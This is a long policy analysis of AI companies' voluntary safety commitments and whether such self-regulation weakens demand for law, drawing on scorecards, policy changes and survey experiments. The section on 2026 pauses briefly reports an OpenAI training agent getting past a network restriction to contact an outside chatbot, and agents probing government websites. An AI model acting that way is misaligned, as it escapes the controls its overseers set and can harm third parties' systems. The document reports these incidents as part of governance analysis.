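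A company also needs a reason to keep its word when doing so becomes expensive. Suppose keeping a promise would cost $50 million, and getting caught breaking it would cost $200 million in lost business. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the expected cost of breaking the promise is $20 million, and a company that cares only about money will break it. Doubling the penalty would raise the expected cost to $40 million, still too little to change the decision. Raising the chance of getting caught to 50% would instead bring it to $100 million, and the company would keep its promise. So a public record can deter a company more than a harsher penalty when almost nobody can see what it is doing.

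### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. The commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

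*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, and Apple, in last place, 13%. The average in the paper's published version is 52%.

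Companies did worst on securing model weights. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so this commitment matters a great deal for the most capable models. The commitment has three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limits on which employees have access. The 16 companies earned 8 of the 48 available points, or 17%, and eleven of them earned none.

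These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. Some of the eleven do little model development of their own, so the commitment didn't suit them. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so companies can disclose something about security without helping thieves.

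The method can also score companies too highly. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in one week. That report could not have lowered OpenAI's score, because Wang and colleagues used no press reports or leaks. Companies that make no images or audio got full marks for labelling them, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

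The vague wording of the commitments made them hard to score. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on only 76% of the 480 decisions before discussing the rest. If careful readers disagree about a quarter of the cases, a company accused of breaking a commitment can usually find an interpretation under which it complied. For example, the companies committed to rewarding people who report flaws, but Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted by Transformer, pointed out that a programme could exclude many problems with the models themselves and still arguably comply. The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

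A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the rest. Membership may have helped them, or companies that already cared more about safety may have been more likely to join. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and which of those steps they would not have taken without it.

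### The Seoul commitments and other scorecards

The promises that sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 were easier to check. The companies told the British and South Korean governments that they would adopt policies for evaluating severe risks from frontier models by a deadline in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, published its grades nine days after the deadline. Ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly met every part of the promise. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

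The deadline let a small nonprofit, the Midas Project, show quickly which companies were late, but it couldn't ensure that their policies were good. The Midas Project found that even companies that had published policies, such as OpenAI and Microsoft, described their risk thresholds vaguely. Adoption has improved since. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that twelve companies had published such frameworks by early 2026. That count isn't limited to the companies that signed in Seoul, so it doesn't show how many signatories eventually kept their commitment.

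The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, covers much more than companies' promises. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and organised them under 35 indicators in six areas. A panel of independent experts then graded eight companies in each area. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe.

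Experts can mark a company down for a plan that exists but wouldn't work, which corrects one weakness of the White House scores. But their grades depend more on who does the marking, and here an organisation with strong views on AI chose the experts and the indicators. OpenAI's 83% and its C+ are compatible because the 83% is mainly a count of things the company has documented, while the C+ is an opinion about whether they are good enough.

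### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over those four years.

The amount promised depends on how one reads the commitment, even though the number makes it sound precise. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled its total every year.

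| Reading of the promise | Units for the team in year 1 | Units in year 4 | Share of all computing in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 20 | 160 | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 machines, for all four years | 20 | 20 | 2.5% |
| That fifth divided over the four years | 5 | 5 | 0.6% |

OpenAI's promise covered only the computing power it had secured "to date", although people often summarise it as if it included computing power acquired later. OpenAI never published how much the team received, so outsiders could not check whether it kept the promise under any reading.

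They eventually learned about this from people inside the company. Leike resigned in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever left. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team's share of compute had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more. If so, OpenAI wasn't keeping its promise on either of the first two readings. It might have been keeping it on the third, but a team with a guaranteed budget would not normally have to keep asking for more.

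OpenAI dissolved the team within days of Leike's resignation, less than a year into its planned four years, and moved the remaining members to other groups. No contract or law entitled the team to the computing power OpenAI had promised, and its leaders could do little except leave. Leike soon joined Anthropic.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 with a more ambitious promise. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need the ASL-3 safeguards. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the necessary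 safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic (2026) says the promise pushed it to build better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 safeguards. Employees knew that a launch depended on the safeguards, so the work became urgent. This is probably the best evidence that a voluntary commitment can change what a company does, but it comes from the company itself, which also says the cost of the safeguards was reasonable.

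Another part of the promise had already lapsed. In 2023 Anthropic said it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it had not defined ASL-4 as promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy specified which capabilities would require ASL-4. But Anthropic had also promised tests that would give early warning of those capabilities, and the new policy didn't include them. It had disclosed the change in a marked-up document linked from its website, where few people would have found it.

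The promise to pause had also become weaker than most people realised. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause through the early versions of Anthropic's policy. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Such a clause is most likely to apply in a close race, when a promise to pause would matter most.

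Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- It could not tell whether some models had passed a threshold. They did well on quick tests of biological knowledge, which was enough to rule out saying that the risk was low but not enough to show that it was high. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
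- Governments had not acted. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and legislators to require the same safeguards, but American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting model weights from the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

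Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". But competition was not a surprise in 2026, and a promise to pause is only worth making if the company might have to keep it while others carry on.

Anthropic had a better argument for the change, which Williams and Freund report: a company that must stop if it finds a dangerous capability has a reason not to find one. This was a real defect in the old policy, but it came from letting a company judge its own models. An independent body that decided when a model had passed a threshold would have much less reason to avoid finding dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause.

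The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps the ASL-3 protections, but protecting weights from theft by foreign governments is now a recommendation for the industry. In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades its own progress. One goal is to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments.

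Williams and Freund point to a less obvious change in Anthropic's policy. The old policy started from strong future safeguards and allowed the company to weaken them if its rivals didn't match them. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if its rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. If every company had the old policy, all of them would start with strong safeguards and have little reason to weaken them, whereas under the new one they could all wait for someone else to strengthen theirs first. Anthropic has promised, though, to make a serious effort to match a competitor's better safeguards when the cost is similar, which would help once a competitor had adopted them.

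Williams and Freund disliked the new version of Anthropic's policy at first, but came to view it more favourably because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company won't keep. They also worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, which is one reason the loss of that promise bothered them less than it bothered others. If well-informed readers didn't believe the promise, it can't have given the public much protection.

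Anthropic never openly broke its promise to pause, because it rewrote the policy first. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between February and 8 July. Frequent corrections make sense when the technology changes this fast, but anyone relying on part of the policy has to keep checking whether that part is still there.

### Stopping without a promise

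Nine months after it withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a model. OpenAI had by then stopped parts of its own work twice.

OpenAI first stopped work partly because of a written rule. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" capabilities in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in real software, or attack well-defended targets, without human help, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). OpenAI's safety framework then required stronger safeguards before development could continue, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI paused the Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements. The commitment worked as a conditional commitment should, because OpenAI set the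 threshold before it knew which model would reach it and acted on preliminary evidence. But OpenAI also decided when the new safeguards were good enough, and it released Astra within a month.

The company went further that August, stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and postponing its largest planned training run. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the evidence about Astra and to the Hugging Face attack. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. That promise did not specify how long a pause should last. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security took substantial engineering work and caused significant delays, and that many Astra projects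 were still waiting on 18 August. OpenAI restarted the postponed run ten days later.

In late September OpenAI paused work again, this time on training, tests and other activities in which its most capable models used tools. Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a network restriction on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which only OpenAI could judge.

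Anthropic CEO Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, he said no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

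Six weeks is a meaningful delay because, as Mathur notes, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic announced the delay in the same month that it sold shares to the public, when investors had good reason to want the next model soon. But Anthropic kept selling its existing models, and fixing 18,000 security issues also protects trade secrets that it would want to protect anyway.

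Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models. The company can use its older models in the meantime, so it gives up only the new model's advantage over them for two weeks. Amodei has suggested a much longer wait, 60 to 90 days, as a possible legal requirement. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks even that timeline is "too fast", according to Common Dreams.

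Outsiders would have trouble checking most of this. They can tell whether a product has been released but not whether a training run has started, and Anthropic announced a delay to a schedule it had not published. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier, and therefore when the 14 days apply. Employees are the most realistic check for now. Thousands of people work at these companies, so a false claim about a pause would be hard to hide from them or keep out of the press. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host could eventually check claims about pauses against the companies' records.

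The pauses weaken the argument that companies need pledges to hold back, since Anthropic did so after abandoning its best-known promise. Its six-week delay also contradicts critics who expected that it would never slow down under the new policy, though it doesn't show that Anthropic would accept a longer delay.

But outsiders can learn very little from a voluntary pause about the occasions when a company should have paused and didn't. If OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for a certain capability, a journalist or an employee can ask why the company carried on after finding it. But nobody could have accused Anthropic of breaking a promise if it had started pretraining in November as planned. The two OpenAI stops also followed serious incidents, when carrying on would have been embarrassing as well as dangerous. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint for its own sake,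 though it came after months of public pressure on the whole industry.

Pledges and pauses are both weak because the company can end them when they become too expensive. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, and he promises that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise has no threshold or test, and it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

Both companies say that restraint by one developer isn't enough. Altman said in August that OpenAI would act "unilaterally in the meantime" while the whole field worked towards shared standards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that controlling the pace of development will take both collective action by the companies and government measures that change their incentives.

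### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the newest collective promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

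The Accord fits on one page. Each company agrees to do the following:

- monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking into systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
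- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the reports

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the Accord as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

The Accord's auditors are a clear improvement on the promises of 2023, which included no way to monitor whether companies kept them. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. One company could hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both would comply. The auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four points requires the company to publish their findings, so the public may learn less from the Accord than from the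 system cards that companies already publish.

The Accord had no deadlines when it was signed. The first ones came out of a meeting on 3 December between the companies and the administration's AI task force, which Trump had set up in October. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for monitoring their models in critical areas by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

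The December deadline will be fairly easy to check if the companies name their auditors. The January standards are internal, so a company could meet that deadline with weak standards and outsiders might not find out. The task force may also provide some public information. It is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), which means by about the beginning of February, just after the January deadline.

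## Whether voluntary safety work lowers the demand for regulation

The signers of the White House Accord could keep all their promises and still leave the public worse off if people conclude from them that a law is unnecessary. Such crowding out requires voters, campaigners or officials to hear about a company's voluntary work, decide that somebody is dealing with the problem, and ask for less regulation or turn to other issues. Legislators then pass a weaker law or none at all.

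Voluntary safety work may change few voters' minds about regulation. If 40% of voters hear about a company's safety work, half of those think it is effective, and a fifth of that half stop supporting a law, only 4% of voters have changed their minds. Officials may matter more, because nearly all of the few legislators who work on AI will have heard of the safety work, and each of them has far more influence over a bill than a voter does.

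### Why a company might volunteer

Companies have many reasons to do more than the law requires. Lyon notes in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that pollution may be a symptom of inefficient production, so cutting it saves money. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) study a more strategic reason in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. People who want a law have to organise and campaign for it, which takes money and effort. A company can avoid the law by improving things just enough that the law is no longer worth fighting for.

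Suppose a law would reduce the harm from a company's factory by $80 million, and a successful campaign for the law would cost the public $30 million. The public would gain $50 million overall. If the company voluntarily reduces the harm by $50 million, the law would reduce it by only another $30 million. That equals the cost of the campaign, so the public would no longer gain anything by campaigning.

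| Cost of winning the law | Voluntary reduction in harm that makes a campaign pointless |
|---|---|
| $10 million | $70 million |
| $30 million | $50 million |
| $60 million | $20 million |
| $80 million or more | None |

A company does the least voluntarily when its opponents would find it hardest to win regulation. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence of this using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Companies cut their toxic releases when the threat grew. So when judging the effect of a voluntary measure, we can't assume that the company would have done the same without the threat of a law.

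Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford, suggests that these may prevent a government tax (Stanford GSB, 2019).

### When the public gains and when it loses

In the example above, the public gains $50 million either way, because the law's $80 million benefit is reduced by the $30 million campaign. The company is better off with the voluntary measure, because a smaller reduction costs it less. If the voluntary measure costs $12 million and complying with the law would cost $32 million, the company saves $20 million. Dana and Nadler, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, accept that crowding out can be beneficial for this sort of reason. They add that the benefits may be smaller than those of regulation and depend on a genuine effort by the company.

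The public can lose if it overestimates what the company has done. Suppose people believe a voluntary measure prevents $50 million of harm when it prevents only $20 million. They don't campaign for regulation, and they end up $30 million worse off than if they had. This is a serious problem with AI because outsiders have trouble measuring how much a safety technique reduces risk.

The public can also lose because campaigners are not the only people at risk. A voluntary measure that satisfies American campaigners may do little for people in other countries. A company can also withdraw a voluntary measure. After two and a half years, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anyone who had decided in 2023 that the promise made a law unnecessary would have had to start campaigning for one in 2026, with much less time before the next generation of models.

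*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, models a contest between a company, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator. Without a regulator, the company may regulate itself to prevent or end a boycott, which helps the activists and hurts the company. With a regulator, the company regulates itself to preempt public regulation, and the activists boycott it to make regulation more likely. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. A regulator who thinks the company may solve the problem on its own has a reason to wait, and the company has a reason to do nothing until regulation looks likely.

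Egorov and Harstad also say their theory fits the fact that the United States has more activism and self-regulation, while public regulation is more common in Europe. AI has followed the same pattern so far. The European Union passed a binding act, while the US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary promises.

### The experiment that found crowding out

The theory assumes that people ask for less regulation when companies do more voluntarily. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this assumption on voters, environmental activists and government officials in the United States.

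Malhotra, Monin and Tomz chose six environmental issues. On each issue, they first gave an argument for and against a strict law and asked people whether the government should adopt it. They then asked people to suppose that every company in the industry had voluntarily taken a certain step, and repeated the question. Finally, they asked people to suppose that only half of the companies had done so. Some people read about a modest step and others about a more ambitious one. The *Supporting Information* by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) gives the wording.

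| Proposed law | Modest voluntary step | More ambitious step |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the sale of bluefin tuna | Stop fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | Stop fishing in 40% |
| Require new cars to get 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | 40 miles per gallon | 50 miles per gallon |
| Ban genetically modified foods | Label them from 2020 | Label them from 2014 |
| Ban neonicotinoids, insecticides that may harm bees | Train farmers to use them safely | Also stop selling them for crops that attract bees |
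| Ban plastic containers for packaged food and drink | Use 30% recycled plastic | Use 70% recycled plastic |
| Ban wind turbines where birds are at risk | Cut bird deaths by 25% | Cut bird deaths by 60% |

One group of activists consisted of 2,374 people who were members of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation organisation, had donated to it or had signed up for its political alerts. Another group had signed an online petition asking Congress to act on climate change. Activists like these are a demanding test because one would expect them to be hard to satisfy.

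Relatively modest voluntary steps made all three groups less likely to want the strict law. The effect was strongest when every company took part. In an earlier version, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) made the stronger claim that the effect appeared only when nearly all companies joined. A company that wants to avoid a law therefore has a reason to get its rivals to sign up too, even if that means settling for a weaker promise. Some of the steps barely went beyond existing rules. For instance, insecticide labels already had to explain how to avoid harming bees, so training farmers added little.

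But most of the proposed laws were drastic, and people could not choose a moderate one instead. Someone who stops supporting a ban on genetically modified food after hearing that all companies will label it might still support a law requiring the labels. The experiment shows that voluntary action can weaken support for the strictest option, but not that it weakens support for regulation in general.

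### Experiments that found little or none

Other researchers have found much smaller effects, and some have found the opposite. In two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, Dana and Nadler found that one company's commitment moderately increased support for regulation, particularly among conservatives. A hypothesis they considered predicted the opposite, that corporate action lowers support for a law because people think the private sector is managing the problem. A company that has already gone cage-free may be the best evidence that a law requiring it would not ruin farmers.

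Kim, Macey and Underhill ran two experiments for *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, with more than 2,800 participants in samples designed to represent the US population. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the usual label for a company's work on social problems. The experiments used real company publicity and the kinds of laws that legislators were debating.

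In the first experiment, some people read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste, and others did not. Some also learned that the company supported or opposed a law that would put a refundable deposit on bottles. Coca-Cola has done both in different places, so this required no deception. The pledges improved people's opinion of the company's morality and credibility but had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. They also didn't make Coca-Cola more persuasive when it took a side.

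For their second experiment, Kim and colleagues chose an issue where crowding out seemed more likely. They picked neonicotinoid insecticides because few people have firm opinions about them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found the most crowding out on that issue. They described what Walmart was doing about the insecticides and included an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100.

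Two opposing effects seem to explain this. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, and people who thought so supported regulation less. But those who read about the efforts also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, a belief associated with more support for regulation. The reassurance that crowding out depends on did occur, but the second effect seems to have outweighed it.

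Walmart is one company, and the original finding by Malhotra and colleagues was mainly about whole industries, so Kim and colleagues also repeated the industry part of that experiment. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points out of 100, and the drop was only marginally significant.

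This is good evidence that voluntary action has little effect on what ordinary people want. It is much weaker evidence about activists and officials, whom Kim and colleagues did not study. They say their results don't show whether voluntary efforts make a company more credible when it lobbies regulators directly, or persuade activists to pressure companies instead of legislators. If crowding out happens mainly among a small number of activists and officials, a survey of the public could miss it completely.

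Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, studied what happens when someone exposes a voluntary measure as empty. He surveyed 2,112 people chosen to represent Swiss voters. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read about voluntary measures by retailers to reduce plastic waste, or by car importers to sell cleaner cars. A third read about the same measures, then a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing (exaggerating how much they do for the environment).

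People who read the accusation rated the companies' measures 0.68 points less effective, on a seven-point scale, than people who read the neutral text. But the accusation did little to increase support for a law. Support for compulsory reporting was 0.16 points higher than among people who had read only about the voluntary measures, a barely significant difference, and support for direct regulation did not differ significantly.

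So critics who show that a company's safety promise is hollow may damage the company without creating any demand for a law. Kolcava concludes that organised petitions and campaigns are a more promising way to hold companies to account than waiting for public opinion to shift.

His experiment also tested crowding out by having some people read about the voluntary measures without the accusation. This did not significantly reduce support for a law in either industry. But people on the left, and those who cared most about the environment, became less supportive of government intervention after reading about the companies' efforts, while support rose slightly on the right. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main results, because the groups may differ in other ways. If they hold, voluntary measures reassure the people most likely to campaign for a law, which fits what Malhotra and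 colleagues found among activists.

Experiments like these probably overstate the effect of any single announcement, because every participant reads about the voluntary measure. They may also miss effects that build up over years, because participants read only one paragraph about a company's promises, while a legislator's staff may meet the company's safety researchers several times.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

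In December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American chemical company. Trust in the industry was already low, and chemical companies expected stricter laws. Canadian producers started a voluntary programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership, so it covered most of the large producers. Malhotra and colleagues found the most crowding out when coverage was this broad.

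Responsible Care did not stop Congress from regulating the chemical industry. In 1986, before the programme reached the United States, Congress required companies to report their releases of toxic chemicals. In 1990, after the programme had arrived, Congress also required plants to plan how to prevent serious accidents.

The programme more plausibly helped to avoid a law after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey proposed a bill that would have made chemical plants consider safer materials and processes, so that an attack on them would do less harm. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in July 2002. The trade association opposed the bill and pointed to a security code it had just added to Responsible Care. The full Senate never voted on the bill. In 2006 Congress passed a weaker law, which let the government set security standards for plants but not require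 any particular measure.

The sequence looks like crowding out among officials, but the industry also lobbied hard against the bill, and many legislators disliked regulation anyway. Nobody can tell how much the voluntary code contributed.

There is better evidence on how the programme affected pollution. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies, using the reports that the 1986 law required. Companies that polluted heavily for their type of business were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined for the reputation and did little of the work, because the association did not punish members who fell short.

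If Responsible Care weakened later laws, the public got very little in return. But the comparison was possible only because a law required every company to report its pollution in the same way, and AI has no equivalent yet. The White House Accord also lacks penalties, although it requires outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked in its early years.

### What people think about self-regulation in AI

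AI companies have made many voluntary commitments, but most people would still prefer the government to be in charge. In December 2025, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether the government or technology companies were responsible, and whether the rules were national or international. These features varied at random, so Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

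Safety mattered most to people, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. They preferred government to companies by only 3 points, and that preference came from China, Germany, the UK and the US. People in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg think people may be more open to private authority where the state is less able to govern a complex technology.

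The preference also depended on what AI was used for. People wanted the government in charge of AI in policing and warfare but had no clear preference about the workplace. The survey did not cover the safety testing of frontier models, so it is unclear who people would want in charge of that.

American surveys that ask about it directly find a much stronger preference. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, in which 65% said government review of the most capable models should be required and 22% said it should be voluntary. Respondents also preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones, by 62% to 24%. Only half of voters under 35 wanted required review.

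Method partly explains the difference from Lundgren and Tallberg's 3 points. Someone who has to choose between whole proposals may accept company control in exchange for a stronger emphasis on safety. A question about whether review should be required or voluntary offers no such trade, so the answers show the preference more clearly. The smaller number is also relevant because a real bill is usually a package.

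In the same survey, support for a strict law depended heavily on the alternative. When the only other option was no regulation, 63% wanted to ban AI more powerful than today's until research proved it safe. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban. Most people who would choose a ban over no regulation are apparently content with something milder, as long as it is binding. This supports the doubt about the experiment by Malhotra and colleagues, in which people could choose only a drastic law or nothing.

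Many Americans are also suspicious of the industry's motives. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, 43% said the regulations AI companies propose are mainly designed to benefit the companies. Only 9% said they are mainly designed to protect the public, while 15% said both equally and 33% didn't know. When the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% would generally give the government the final say and 16% the companies.

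### Whether it happens with AI

High support for regulation in these surveys is compatible with crowding out, because everyone who took part lives in a world where AI companies already do safety research and talk about it. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of voters wanted compulsory review. If 75% would have wanted it had the companies done nothing, their work lowered support by 10 points, but if only 55% would have, it raised support by 10 points. To find out which is true, a researcher would have to show some people the companies' safety work, leave others uninformed, and compare their answers.

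Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether AI companies' voluntary safety work lowers support for regulation. The closest study is *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), in which Brodeur, Cook and Valenta gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages reduced support for regulation, so reassuring messages can change opinions about regulating AI, but none of these messages were about companies restraining themselves.

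A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could tell one group that a single company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, tell another that all the leading companies do, and tell a third nothing about testing. Participants would then say whether they supported a law requiring independent tests, a stricter law, and a milder one. Congressional staff would be the most useful participants but also the hardest to recruit.

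Until someone does this, the environmental experiments are the best guide, and they suggest that the effect on the general public is small. Distrust probably makes it smaller, because people have to believe that a voluntary measure works before it can reassure them. Few people who see the industry's proposals as self-serving are likely to trust its safety claims, and news of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems gives them another reason for doubt.

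The condition that nearly all companies take part is only partly met. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on the 2023 commitments, which is broad participation for an industry with few frontier developers, but only six signed the 2026 Accord. Differences in how well companies keep their commitments may matter less for crowding out than one would expect. Malhotra and colleagues simply told people that every company had agreed to act, and people get much the same message from a photograph of chief executives signing a document at the White House.

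Voluntary safety work could also crowd out regulation by making it seem less urgent. Voters may still tell pollsters that AI companies need binding rules but no longer care enough to call a senator or choose a candidate over the issue. Surveys that ask only whether people support a law would not detect this change. Legislators do notice it, and they can easily postpone a popular law that few people care strongly about.

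California, New York and Illinois all passed AI laws after the companies made their voluntary commitments, so those commitments did not prevent legislation altogether. They may have weakened the laws, but the companies' lobbying and technical advice to lawmakers could also have done so, and the laws alone don't show which was responsible.

Distrust of AI companies does not automatically help regulation, either. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) appeared in Axios in September, just after four leading companies endorsed a possible pause. It reports that critics quickly objected that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could lock in their lead. The investor Gavin Baker said Amodei was surely sincere in proposing new rules, but that the rules would also be good for his business. Trump administration officials, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, had repeatedly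 dismissed the push for oversight as an attempt at regulatory capture. People who distrust the companies this much are unlikely to think voluntary safety work makes a law unnecessary, but they may oppose a law because the companies asked for it.

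## How company research and expertise enter the law

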